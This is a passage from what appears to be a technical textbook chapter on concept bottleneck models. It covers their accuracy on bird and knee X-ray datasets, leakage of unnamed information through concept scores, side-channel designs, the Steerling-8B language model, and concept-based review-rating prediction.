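The earlier cases used tables with named columns, such as age or prior arrests. A photograph has no such columns, so a concept bottleneck model (CBM), the two-step design described earlier, uses a neural network to estimate concepts and then predicts the label from them. On the standard collection of bird photographs, such models have come within a few percentage points of the accuracy of ordinary networks. But an October 2026 audit suggests that much of this accuracy comes from something other than the named concepts.

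### Three ways to train the two steps

The training data for *Concept Bottleneck Models* consist of images, each with a label and a list of true concept values. Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary image network and resize one layer so that it has exactly one unit per concept. Everything up to that layer becomes the concept step g, and everything after it becomes the final step f. They compare three ways of training:

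- **Independent:** f learns to predict the label from the true concepts, and g separately learns to predict the concepts from the image. Only at test time does f receive g's estimates.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, in the same way, and f then learns from g's estimates, including their mistakes.
- **Joint:** both steps learn together by minimising (label error) + λ × (concept error).

In joint training, λ controls how closely the scores match the concepts. Lowering it lets the scores depart from the concepts when that helps predict the label. At λ = 0, the model is an ordinary end-to-end network whose units have no connection to the concepts.

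For birds, the final step is linear, with one weight for each pair of concept and species. The 112 concepts and 200 species give 22,400 weights, so a person can check the formula for one species but could hardly check the whole model. For knee X-rays, the final step is a small neural network, though Koh and colleagues found that a linear version was about as accurate.

### Birds, knees and two different gaps

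The bird collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 or CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The knee collection has 36,369 X-rays, and the task is to predict a grade from 0 to 3 for the severity of osteoarthritis. Its ten concepts describe signs such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. These were the results in 2020, with root mean squared error as the measure for knees:

| Model | Birds, species wrong | Knees, error in grade |
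|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| End-to-end network that also learns the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |
| Joint concept model | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential concept model | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent concept model | 24.0% | 0.435 |

In bird species identification, the accuracy gap was 2.4 percentage points for the joint model and more than 6 for the other two models. In the knee task, the gap was slightly negative.

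One reason for the difference is that the knee concepts nearly define the grade, since radiologists use them to assign it. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) predicted the grade from the radiologists' concept readings and got an error of 0.16. The square of that error is about 15% of the concept model's squared error. Most of the concept model's error therefore comes from misreading the X-rays, and the concepts leave out little of the information needed to assign the grade.

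The knee concepts also reduce fitting error. Two X-rays with the same grade can show different signs, so ten readings teach a network more than the grade alone. The sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the end-to-end network. Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the concepts determine the label apart from noise. With plenty of data, the fitting errors satisfy

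(error of independent concept model) / (error of direct model) ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d the number of inputs, σ_Y² the noise in the label and σ_C² the noise in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs and a label four times as noisy as the concepts, the limit is 0.21, so the concept model has about a fifth of the direct model's fitting error or less. If the label has almost no noise, the limit is close to 1 and guarantees no advantage.

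Bird species are much closer to that second case, because a photograph's species name is rarely in doubt. The bird concepts also add less information than the knee concepts, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels. The labels show which species resemble each other, but not how photographs of the same species differ.

The network in the second row of the table is a fairer comparison because it had the same extra labels as the concept models. Compared with that network, the joint model's gap on birds grows to 3.7 points, and its lead on knees shrinks from 0.023 to 0.007, which is within the variation between training runs. The lead on knees therefore came mostly from the extra labels.

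### Correcting a concept by hand

The design's main attraction is that a person can correct it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artifact, she can replace the model's estimate with her own reading, and the final step recalculates the grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the true values in the dataset. In the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate once all ten were correct, because its final step had learned from true values. When λ was too small, the joint model's scores matched the concepts so poorly that replacing them with the true values slightly increased its error.

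Corrections are more awkward on birds. The joint and sequential models use raw scores that have no fixed value for "yes", so the researchers set each corrected score near the top or bottom of its range in the training data. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts, such as all the wing colours. The simulation also overstates how much corrections would help in practice, because the corrected values come from labels shared by all photographs of a species and so partly reveal the species.

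One clear benefit of the bottleneck was that it reduced errors when the birds' backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The end-to-end network misidentified the species 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the joint concept model. Each concept belongs to several species, so it had appeared against several backgrounds in training, which made the background a less useful shortcut.

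### One description for every bird of a species

The original CUB data describe each photograph with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as "black leg" or "spotted belly". One crowd worker, not a bird expert, annotated each photograph, and different workers might call the same belly red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues reduced these inconsistencies by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled as having black wings, every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had after the vote, which left 112.

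Voting removes some mistakes but introduces others, because males, females and young birds of one species can look different, and a perched bird may hide its legs or tail. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the shared labels agree with the original annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that workers marked as certain raises this to just 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species label marks as absent.

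A model that reported exactly what the worker saw would have a concept accuracy of 82% against the shared labels, but the concept models of 2020 scored about 97%. To score that high, a model has to assign a species' typical features even when they aren't visible, which means using other clues to identify the species.

The shared labels also make the final step almost trivial. There are only 200 different lists of concepts, one for each species, so an independent model's final step can learn which list belongs to which species. It gets the species right whenever the concept step predicts a list close enough to the correct one.

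Saralajew and colleagues tested how well species can be predicted from the concepts in a particular picture by training classifiers on the true per-image annotations, with no access to the image. The best classifier, a small neural network, correctly identified 37.5% of the birds. Published accuracies for concept models are usually 70% or more.

The researchers call 37.5% a reference value, not a ceiling. The annotations contain errors and record only yes or no, while an image also shows how yellow a wing is or how long a beak is, which a model could legitimately use. The classifiers also had only about 24 training photographs per species, so fitting error may have lowered the figure. Careful expert annotations might support a much higher accuracy, but how much higher is unknown.

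### How a score can carry the species

Leakage is task information that concept scores carry beyond what the concept names express. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure it by its effect on accuracy:

leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

For example, suppose two equally common species both have curved beaks. The true concept is "yes" in every photograph, so nobody could use it to tell the species apart, and the best possible accuracy is 50%. But the concept network is more confident about species A, whose beak is larger. It gives A a score of 0.97 and B a score of 0.85. The final step can then compute

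s = 100 × (ĉ − 0.91)

and answer A whenever s is positive. Since s is 6 for A and −6 for B, the model is always right. Its leakage is 50 percentage points, and its gap to a perfect black box is zero.

Leakage also means that accurately correcting a concept score can make the prediction wrong. Suppose someone looks at a bird of species B, sees that its beak is curved and raises the score from 0.85 to 1. Now s is 9, and the model changes its answer from B, which was correct, to A.

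Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, produced this effect with handwritten digits. They removed every four and five from the data, then used "is a four" and "is a five" as the only concepts. Both concepts are false for every remaining digit, so they can't help distinguish odd digits from even ones. But a second network, given only the two concept scores, distinguished odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores still varied with each digit's shape, and the second network learned to use that variation.

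This was sequential training, in which the concept step never sees the final label. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) calls sequential training a "zero-leakage protocol" and reports 73.75% accuracy on CUB with it. The digit experiment shows that the name is wrong, because the concept step's output can still contain information about the label even when training gives it no incentive to add any.

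Joint training rewards a model for putting information into a concept score beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu and colleagues trained knee models that used a single concept. Depending on the concept, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80 when the model used the radiologists' true value, but between 0.44 and 0.50 when it used a jointly trained score. The best jointly trained one-concept model matched an independent model that used all ten concepts.

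### Detecting leakage

The accuracy formula can miss leakage because mistakes in recognising the concepts can cancel out the benefit of the leaked information. With all ten knee concepts, the joint model's error is 0.42, compared with 0.16 using the true concepts, so the formula gives zero leakage, even though the one-concept results show that joint training does leak.

The formula also depends on which labels count as true. The shared CUB labels identify every species, so they would allow 100% accuracy, which no model could exceed. Leakage on CUB can therefore be measured only with the per-image annotations.

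Other tests measure information directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies two published leakage scores. The first is how much more information a predicted concept has about the label than the concept's true value does, and the second is the extra information two predicted concepts have about each other. An ordinary concept model scored 0.052 and 0.012. An energy-based variant scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore a good sign only if the prediction depends on the concepts.

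A simpler test is to replace the concepts with nonsense. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, used random strings of letters as concepts for photographs from 100 categories, and accuracy stayed above 85%. Terms from Roman law worked as well. The models they tested belong to a newer type, in which both steps are linear and a language model usually writes the concepts. If z is the network's description of the image, such a model computes

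ŷ = W₂(W₁z) = (W₂W₁)z

With enough concepts, the product W₂W₁ can equal any matrix, so the model can match any linear classifier on z, regardless of what the concepts are called. Putting a non-linear layer inside the concept step makes accuracy depend on the choice of concepts again.

### Soft and hard concepts

The scores in these examples are soft, meaning they can take any value in a range. A hard concept can only be yes or no. In the two-species example, rounding turns both 0.97 and 0.85 into 1, which removes the leakage.

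Rounding can sharply reduce accuracy. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) trained models on computer-generated scenes to name an object's shape through concepts that predict it only weakly. The black box and the soft concept model were both 100% accurate, but a model with hard concepts reached only 29.7%. Testing only the soft model would have led to the conclusion that the concepts were sufficient.

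On CUB, however, the same change lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 75.5%. Eight yes-or-no answers are enough to distinguish 256 species, and these models give many more, so together the hard answers still identify the bird. A network that recognises a species by its head can fill in all the typical concepts of that species, including the colour of a tail it can't see.

A stricter remedy combines hard concepts with independent training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy because the two steps can't adapt to each other. Training the final step on the concept probabilities instead improves the label predictions but corrupts the concepts, as Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) describe in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. On CUB, even the strict version doesn't solve the problem of the filled-in tail, because that information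 enters in the concept step.

### Where the audit found the accuracy

Saralajew and colleagues tried to find the source of the extra accuracy on CUB. They froze each model's concept scores and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to name the species from those scores alone.

A joint concept model trained on per-image labels was 58.2% accurate. The probe reached 57.2% from that model's soft concept scores and 52.1% from the same scores rounded to yes or no. The rounded scores identified the species more accurately than the true annotations did, by about 15 percentage points. With the shared species labels, rounding lowered the probe's accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%.

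The next experiment restricted how much of the image each concept score could use. In a standard image network, a score for beak shape can depend on the whole bird and its surroundings. The researchers replaced this network with one that processes small patches and takes each concept's score from the single best-matching patch. They used the shared labels and images of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Evidence for each concept | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
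|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels, joint training | 70.6% | 55.0% |

Using the largest patches instead of the whole image lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Most of the species information in the scores therefore came from outside the patch. Joint training (last row) raised species accuracy by 12 points but made the scores 20 points less accurate for the concepts they are named after.

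Leakage accounts for only part of the 29 points. A small patch can't show the shape of a whole wing, so some legitimate evidence is lost too. The two networks also differ in more than the size of their input area, and Saralajew and colleagues don't treat the comparison as an exact breakdown. The remaining 42.8% still includes some leakage, because the concept accuracy of 90.4% is higher than the 82% that visible evidence would give.

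### Covering part of the bird

Each score in the patch model comes from one known patch, so the researchers could check whether that patch was near the right part of the bird. After training on the shared labels, the patch was close to the named part for 80% of head concepts, 21% of wing concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model mostly predicted concepts for the rest of the bird from its head, which is the most distinctive part. Training on per-image labels changed these figures to 59%, 39% and 8%. Limiting a model to small patches therefore doesn't ensure that it uses the right ones.

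The occlusion test works on any concept model. For each concept present in a photograph, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part it refers to, such as the wing for "yellow wing", and measured how far the score fell. They repeated this with a random area and an unrelated body part. If a score depends on the wing, blurring the wing should lower it much more than blurring anything else.

The patch model scores each concept from −1 to 1. Blurring the part of the bird that a concept describes lowered its score by 0.44 on average, compared with 0.28 for blurring an unrelated part and 0.08 for blurring a random area. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.76, but blurring the matching part for other concepts lowered their scores by only 0.14.

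The researchers also tested a concept embedding model, which passes extra numbers to the final step along with each concept. When they blurred the relevant part of the bird, the model's concept scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.03, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. Someone watching only the concept scores would have had little sign that the prediction had changed.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) reports a similar result for tails. Even large masks over the tail hardly changed the models' confident predictions of its colour and shape, probably because the models inferred these from other features, such as the colour of the chest. This is hard to test with real birds because their features occur in fixed combinations. *SUB* (2025) therefore provides 38,400 synthetic pictures of CUB species in which one attribute differs from the real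 bird.

### How large the gap on birds might be

In the equation for the accuracy gap, information loss lowers a concept model's accuracy, while leakage raises it by carrying the missing information in the scores for other concepts. The reported gap shows only the net effect, so it can be small because the concepts are good or because the leakage is large.

Almudévar and colleagues demonstrated this on CUB by giving their concept model only 12 of 27 groups of attributes. The model was still 77.6% accurate, compared with 77.4% for a black box. When the researchers corrected many of the model's concepts, its error could rise, as in the two-species example.

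The end-to-end network of 2020 identified 82.5% of the birds, 2.4 points more than the joint concept model and 45 points more than the 37.5% that the per-image annotations support. Leakage narrows the first gap, while annotation errors and the loss of differences of degree widen the second. The gap for a model that used only the named concepts probably lies somewhere between the two, but that range is too wide to settle whether relying on concepts greatly reduces accuracy on this task.

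Some leakage may be acceptable to a user who mainly wants accurate predictions, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defends it. But a user who wants to check the reasons for a prediction needs to know how much of the accuracy depends on the concepts.

The knee result is more trustworthy. Joint training leaks extra information through the scores there too, but the independent model's final step learned only from the radiologists' readings, so it could not learn to use information hidden in the scores. Its error was 0.435, about the same as the end-to-end network's 0.441. The readings also vary between X-rays of the same grade, so a network can't predict them just by guessing the grade and filling in a standard list of signs.

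## Models that let unnamed information past the concepts

In the bird models, extra information about the species travelled inside scores named after wings and beaks. Some designers prefer to give that information a path of its own. They accept that the named concepts are incomplete and add a side channel, which carries whatever else the network finds useful to the final step. The score for a label then has a named part and an unnamed part:

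s = (b + w₁ĉ₁ + … + wₖĉₖ) + r(x)

A person can read the bracket, which uses only concept scores, but not r(x), which a neural network computes from the raw input x. If r(x) is always zero, the model is an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but if r(x) is large enough, the concepts hardly affect the prediction.

In a hybrid post-hoc model, a separate predictor computes r(x) as a single number, which the model adds to the score from the concepts. A hybrid concept model has extra units z₁ to zₘ alongside the concept scores. These units have no names or training targets, and a linear final step turns them into r(x) = v₁z₁ + … + vₘzₘ. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) also describes residual models whose final step is a neural network. In these models the concepts and the extra units can interact, so the score no longer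 separates cleanly into a part from the concepts and a part from the extra units.

Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, hide the side channel inside the concepts. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the image, aᵢ for "present" and bᵢ for "absent", and mixes them according to the concept score:

ĉᵢaᵢ + (1 − ĉᵢ)bᵢ = bᵢ + ĉᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

With a linear final step, the right-hand side contributes one term that doesn't depend on the concept score and another that multiplies the score by a weight. This weight varies with the image because aᵢ and bᵢ do. To fit the formula above, wᵢ can be set to the average weight over the training images, and r(x) can hold everything else. Because r(x) depends on the image, the model can assign different species to two birds with identical concept scores.

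Other designs use the side channel to choose a rule. A concept memory reasoner learns a list of logical rules, and a neural network picks which one to apply to the concepts. A deep concept reasoner generates a new rule for every case. People can read each rule but can't see why the network chose it, which was also the problem with TICL3's local formulas. Debot and Marra describe a case in which five concepts are all present. The network might generate a rule that requires all five, one that requires only the first two, or one that requires nothing and so ignores the concepts, and each would give the answer "yes".

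### Accuracy with very few concepts

Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) compared several designs in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, using the bird collection and 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. They used the full concept sets, then only 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 animal concepts. Their own design, the residual stochastic model, is explained below.

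| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Hard concept model, no side channel | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Linear formula on the true concepts | 100% | 84.9% | 100% | 76.2% |

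With the full concept sets, the hard model is almost as accurate as the black box, though this black box is much less accurate on birds than the 2020 network, which identified 82.5% of them. With few concepts, the hard model falls 17 percentage points behind on birds and 24 on animals. Both side-channel models recover nearly all of that lost accuracy.

All the models have a linear final step, and a linear formula given the correct values of all nine animal concepts would be right 76.2% of the time (last row). The side-channel models reach almost 92%, so at least 15 points of their accuracy must come from something other than the named concepts.

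On birds, a linear formula with the true values of just 22 concepts would beat the black box by 20 points. The hard model's trouble there is that it misreads the concepts, and 22 yes-or-no answers leave little redundancy to absorb mistakes. So the side channel may be making up for misread concepts as well as missing ones. (The 84.9% is flattering in any case, since it relies on the shared species labels.)

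### Corrections that don't get through

A person who corrects a concept changes only the named part of the score. If r(x) already determines the answer, the correction doesn't change it. Marcou and colleagues produced this failure by giving their model 500 unnamed units. Without special training, the model's accuracy on birds hardly changed, no matter how many of the 22 concepts they corrected.

One remedy is to practise corrections during training. The intervention loss adds a term to the training objective:

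L_int = average label error when every concept has its true value

The final step then has to predict well from correct concepts, which encourages it to use them. With this term, the model with 500 unnamed units responded to corrections about as well as one with 20. Concept embedding models need a similar addition to training, in which a quarter of the concepts are corrected at random. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* shows that without it, the models barely respond to corrections when the concept set is small.

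With a side channel, correcting a concept's score can also make a correct prediction wrong. Suppose a knee's grade is the number of signs of disease it shows, out of two. One sign, a bone spur, is a named concept, and the model learns about the other through the side channel. A knee with both signs has a grade of 2. The model mistakenly scores the spur 0, but the side channel has learned to make up for such mistakes and supplies the full 2. If a radiologist then corrects the spur's score to 1, the predicted grade rises from the correct 2 to 3.

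The residual stochastic model deals with this by letting a correction move the side channel too. It treats the concept scores and the unnamed scores as jointly normal variables, and for each image it estimates their averages and how they vary together. When someone changes the score of concept i by Δ, the expected value of unnamed score j moves by

Δ × covariance(i, j) / variance(i)

In the knee example, if the covariance equaled minus the variance, the side channel would fall by 1 as the spur's score rose by 1, and the grade would stay at 2.

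On the 22-concept bird data, correcting every concept raised this model's accuracy from 68.2% to over 90%. It also did better than the concept embedding model when only a few concepts were corrected, which is more realistic. With all 85 animal concepts corrected, however, its accuracy stayed below the 100% that a linear formula gets from the same values. Marcou and colleagues warn that the estimated covariances may be weak, in which case a correction barely changes the side channel. The shared species labels inflate the bird figures here too.

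### The case for leakage

The strongest defence of these models is the June 2026 paper on information leakage by Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who also co-designed concept embedding models. He argues that concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because nobody can list and label in advance every property that a future task might need. He also cites surveys in which people put accuracy ahead of interpretability. If a model has to be accurate to be used, it needs the missing information, and the useful question is where in the model to put it.

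He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Write I(A; B | C) for how much B reveals about A to someone who already knows C. Let Y be the label, X the input, C the true concepts, R the unnamed part of the model's representation and Ĉᵢ the part that changes when someone corrects concept i. The conditions are

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)
- **Localisation:** I(Y; Ĉᵢ | R, the other concept scores) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other true concepts)

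Sufficiency means that the side channel holds everything the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts. Localisation means that a concept's score contributes as much as the concept itself would, so the concept's information hasn't moved into the side channel. The paper proves that, under some assumptions, minimising the intervention loss is the same as maximising sufficiency. It conjectures that localisation follows too, because the simplest way for a network to predict well after corrections is to use each concept's information from the score that gets corrected.

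The main evidence is a hybrid model with 22 named bird concepts and 500 unnamed units, trained with the intervention loss. It identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained concept model, and its concept scores were almost as accurate. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five largest weights for each species. Two independent models trained from different random starts shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the intervention loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people who call the independent model interpretable would not say the same of the hybrid.

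The weight comparison can mislead because it includes only the top five weights, and five hundred small weights can easily add up to more than five large ones. The hybrid is 25.7 points more accurate than the independent model, so the two must predict different species in at least a quarter of the photographs. Since they predict the concepts about equally well, most of those differences probably come from the unnamed units, even though the largest weights don't show this.

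A model that responds well to corrections is not necessarily readable. The same paper took an ordinary black box, picked 22 of its internal units and trained it with the intervention loss, without training those units to predict concepts. Overwriting the units with true concept values then improved the model's accuracy. The paper treats this as a sign of localisation, and the units did come to track the concepts to some extent (an average AUC of 0.81). But the result also means a network can be trained to respond to corrections while the rest of its calculation stays as opaque as before.

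The two conditions also have a gap, because a model can satisfy both while ignoring every concept and predicting the label entirely from its side channel. This happens when the concepts are so redundant that the label follows from them even with any one missing, which makes the right-hand side of both conditions zero. The paper does say that the conditions concern where information is stored, and that the final step must also use it properly.

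### Partial corrections

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, (2026) proved that correcting a concept can raise the expected error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency is arbitrarily close to perfect. As in the knee example, the correction changes the concept but not the side channel, so the final step receives a combination it never learned to handle.

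To see how often this happens, they trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts, using annotations of the individual photographs. In models trained without the intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. In models trained with it, the same corrections lowered the label loss by 0.0019. This benefit is small, perhaps because these annotations don't reveal the species.

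People are unlikely to check 50 concepts, so the researchers also followed the loss through 512 random orders of correction. Even with the intervention loss, 91.2% of these paths passed through a point where the average loss was higher than with no corrections at all. They then added a second term, which penalises every step that makes things worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

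This cut the share of harmful paths to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%. A path counts as harmful however small the rise, so the percentages make the harm sound worse than it was. The worst rise on a path averaged 0.0054 before the new term and 0.0004 after it. However, these averages over many photographs don't show how large the rise could be for a single image, which would matter to a radiologist correcting one X-ray.

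### Whether there was ever a bottleneck

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary concept models also let unnamed information through. If so, the defence of side channels is stronger. Training requires each score to carry information about its concept, but doesn't prevent it from carrying other information too. In principle, a single score could encode the whole image and still meet the training requirement.

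They measured how much the models' internal scores reveal about properties that nobody had included as concepts. On MPI3D, a collection of pictures of simple objects in different positions, a black box's representation removed 35% of the uncertainty about such a property, beyond what the true concepts already explained. A standard concept model removed 28%, so it had filtered out rather little. A concept embedding model removed 43%, more than the black box. (On another collection, the concept embedding model retained much less than the black box.)

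One remedy is to block unnamed information instead of giving it a side channel. An extra penalty pulls each concept's score towards +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, which leaves no room for differences of degree. On MPI3D, the strictest version removed all the unnamed information, and accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.9%. On birds, accuracy fell only from 77.6% to 73.5%, but the model still held much of the unnamed information it had started with (2.4% by the same measure, down from 3.8%). Removing all of it would probably lower accuracy by more than those four points.

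Both camps agree that ordinary concept models leak information, but Almudévar and colleagues want to stop the leakage and Espinosa Zarlenga wants to control it. An explicit side channel has at least one practical advantage over hidden leakage, because someone can switch the channel off and see what changes.

### Switching the side channel off

Debot and Marra turn this into a measure. They run the model twice on each case, once normally and once with the side channel fixed at a value that doesn't depend on the input. The sidechannel independence score, or SIS, is the share of cases in which the predicted label stays the same:

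SIS = (cases with the same prediction both ways) / (all cases)

A score of 1 means that the concepts alone would have given every prediction. This is a stricter test than checking whether corrections work, because a model can respond well to corrections and still take much of its answer from the side channel. It also addresses one of Espinosa Zarlenga's complaints, that critics of leakage call models uninterpretable without saying what measurement would prove them wrong.

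Debot and Marra tested five designs on photographs of celebrities' faces and on pairs of handwritten digits that the model has to add. Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the digits, where the concepts (which digit is in each picture) fully determine the sum and some of the models could have worked it out from them. The models used the side channel because nothing in their training discouraged it.

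Adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs changed this. On the digits, models with a neural network as the final step became both accurate and independent of the side channel, while linear models could not be both at once. Debot and Marra explain why with a smaller example. Suppose the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear formula can express that, but the side channel can supply "the first without the second" and "the second without the first", and the final step only has to add them. So a side channel can make up for form loss as well as information loss. When it makes up for form loss, a better formula would remove the need for it without new concepts.

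On the faces, the penalty reduced accuracy surprisingly little for a linear model, from 84.94% to 84.75%. In the formula for whether a person looks young, many of the largest weights had belonged to unnamed units. After the penalty, they belonged to concepts such as grey hair, so most of the side channel's contribution there was evidently unnecessary.

A model can have a high SIS even if its concepts contribute nothing. For example, if it predicts "no" in 90% of cases with its side channel and always predicts "no" without it, its SIS is 0.9. The score also depends on the choice of fixed value. Models trained with the penalty learned a suitable value, while the others were given the average of their side-channel outputs, an input they had never been trained on. This may explain part of the others' low score.

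### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An ordinary language model turns the text into a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and computes a score for every possible next word from it. Steerling fills in masked words in blocks instead of writing one word at a time, but the last step is the same. Just before that step, it splits the hidden state into three parts:

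h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum over 33,732 known concepts, such as topics and tones of writing. Each concept has its own direction, which the model multiplies by a score between 0 and 1. The second part, û, is a similar sum over a much larger number of unknown concepts, which the model learns without names. The residual ε is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score of a word y splits in the same way:

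s(y) = k̂·W(y) + û·W(y) + ε·W(y)

where W(y) is the list of weights for that word. This is the formula from the start of the section, with û and ε together as the unnamed part.

The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to the original hidden state. Any language model's hidden state could be split this way, so the exact split alone is little evidence that the known concepts play a real role. Training gives them that role by rewarding concept scores that match labels on the text, randomly dropping the residual, and penalising overlap between the known and unknown parts. Early on, training also replaces the predicted concepts with the labelled ones to discourage leakage.

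The labels come from another model, since no person could annotate over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The concept names seem good. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated them 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted a list of typical words, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. The labels on particular passages are rougher, averaging 2.94 out of 5 for relevance as judged by a language model.

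Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the concepts and how much from less training. Madsen and colleagues got better evidence by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concept layer lowered performance slightly, and the effect did not grow with scale.

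How much the known concepts contribute to a prediction is harder to judge. Madsen and colleagues report that in larger models, more of the prediction comes from concepts and less from the residual, but the concepts here include unknown ones. Suppose a word has a score of 10, with 3 from known concepts, 6 from unknown ones and 1 from the residual. Nine tenths of the score comes from concepts, but a reader can name the concepts behind only three tenths. Even these shares can mislead, because adding the same amount to every word's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. The prediction depends on how much each part adds to the chosen word's lead over other words. A more direct test would be Debot and Marra's, which fixes û and ε at constant values and counts how many predicted words stay the same.

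The named part can also mislead. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The formula would still show exactly how much that concept added to each word's score, but the concept's name would explain only part of the reason.

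## Predicting review ratings from concepts a language model proposes

Predicting a review's star rating from its text is a much smaller language task than Steerling-8B's, and it allows a direct comparison of readable and opaque models. In *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025) used 40,000 Amazon reviews from four product categories. Each rating from one to five stars was equally common, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

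The most readable model was VADER, a fixed dictionary of positive and negative words with rules for combining them. Four models learned from TF-IDF word weights, which are higher for words that appear often in a review and lower for words that appear in most reviews. Two of these, naive Bayes and logistic regression, are readable in principle. The last model was a version of the language model BERT already trained to rate product reviews. The table shows the percentage of ratings each model got exactly right.

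| Model | Phones | Office | Automotive | Video games | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VADER | 28.8 | 31.9 | 27.9 | 24.9 | 28.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 44.0 | 54.3 | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.7 |
| Logistic regression | 48.1 | 53.8 | 49.9 | 50.2 | 50.5 |
| Support vector machine | 48.0 | 55.7 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| Neural network | 48.8 | 54.6 | 48.1 | 51.6 | 50.8 |
| BERT | 53.8 | 55.8 | 55.1 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
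| Logistic regression with BERT's score added | 53.7 | 59.0 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 55.4 |

Given the same word weights, logistic regression is only 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the neural network. It is 4 points less accurate than BERT, but BERT had also learned from other reviews, which may account for some of the difference. The model in the last row is slightly more accurate than BERT alone, though one of its inputs is the output of a black box.

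Even the best model predicts the wrong rating almost half the time. *Seeing stars* (Pang and Lee, 2005) gives some reasons why this task is hard. Reviewers use the scale differently, so one person's high praise can sound lukewarm. The text also doesn't always support the rating, and no model can remove either source of noise.

The logistic regression is also less readable than one might expect. It has a separate weight for each combination of word and rating, so a reader would have to look through thousands of numbers, most of which mean little on their own. A shorter formula would need inputs closer to the reasons people give for a rating, such as the quality of the food or the service.

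### Letting a language model write the questions

Someone has to choose those inputs and then find their values in every review. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, gave both jobs to GPT-4. Their Text Bottleneck Model (TBM) starts with no concepts and repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and some training texts that the current formula gets wrong, preferably texts with similar answers to the existing questions. It proposes a new concept that would tell them apart, with a question, a list of permitted answers and instructions for choosing between them.
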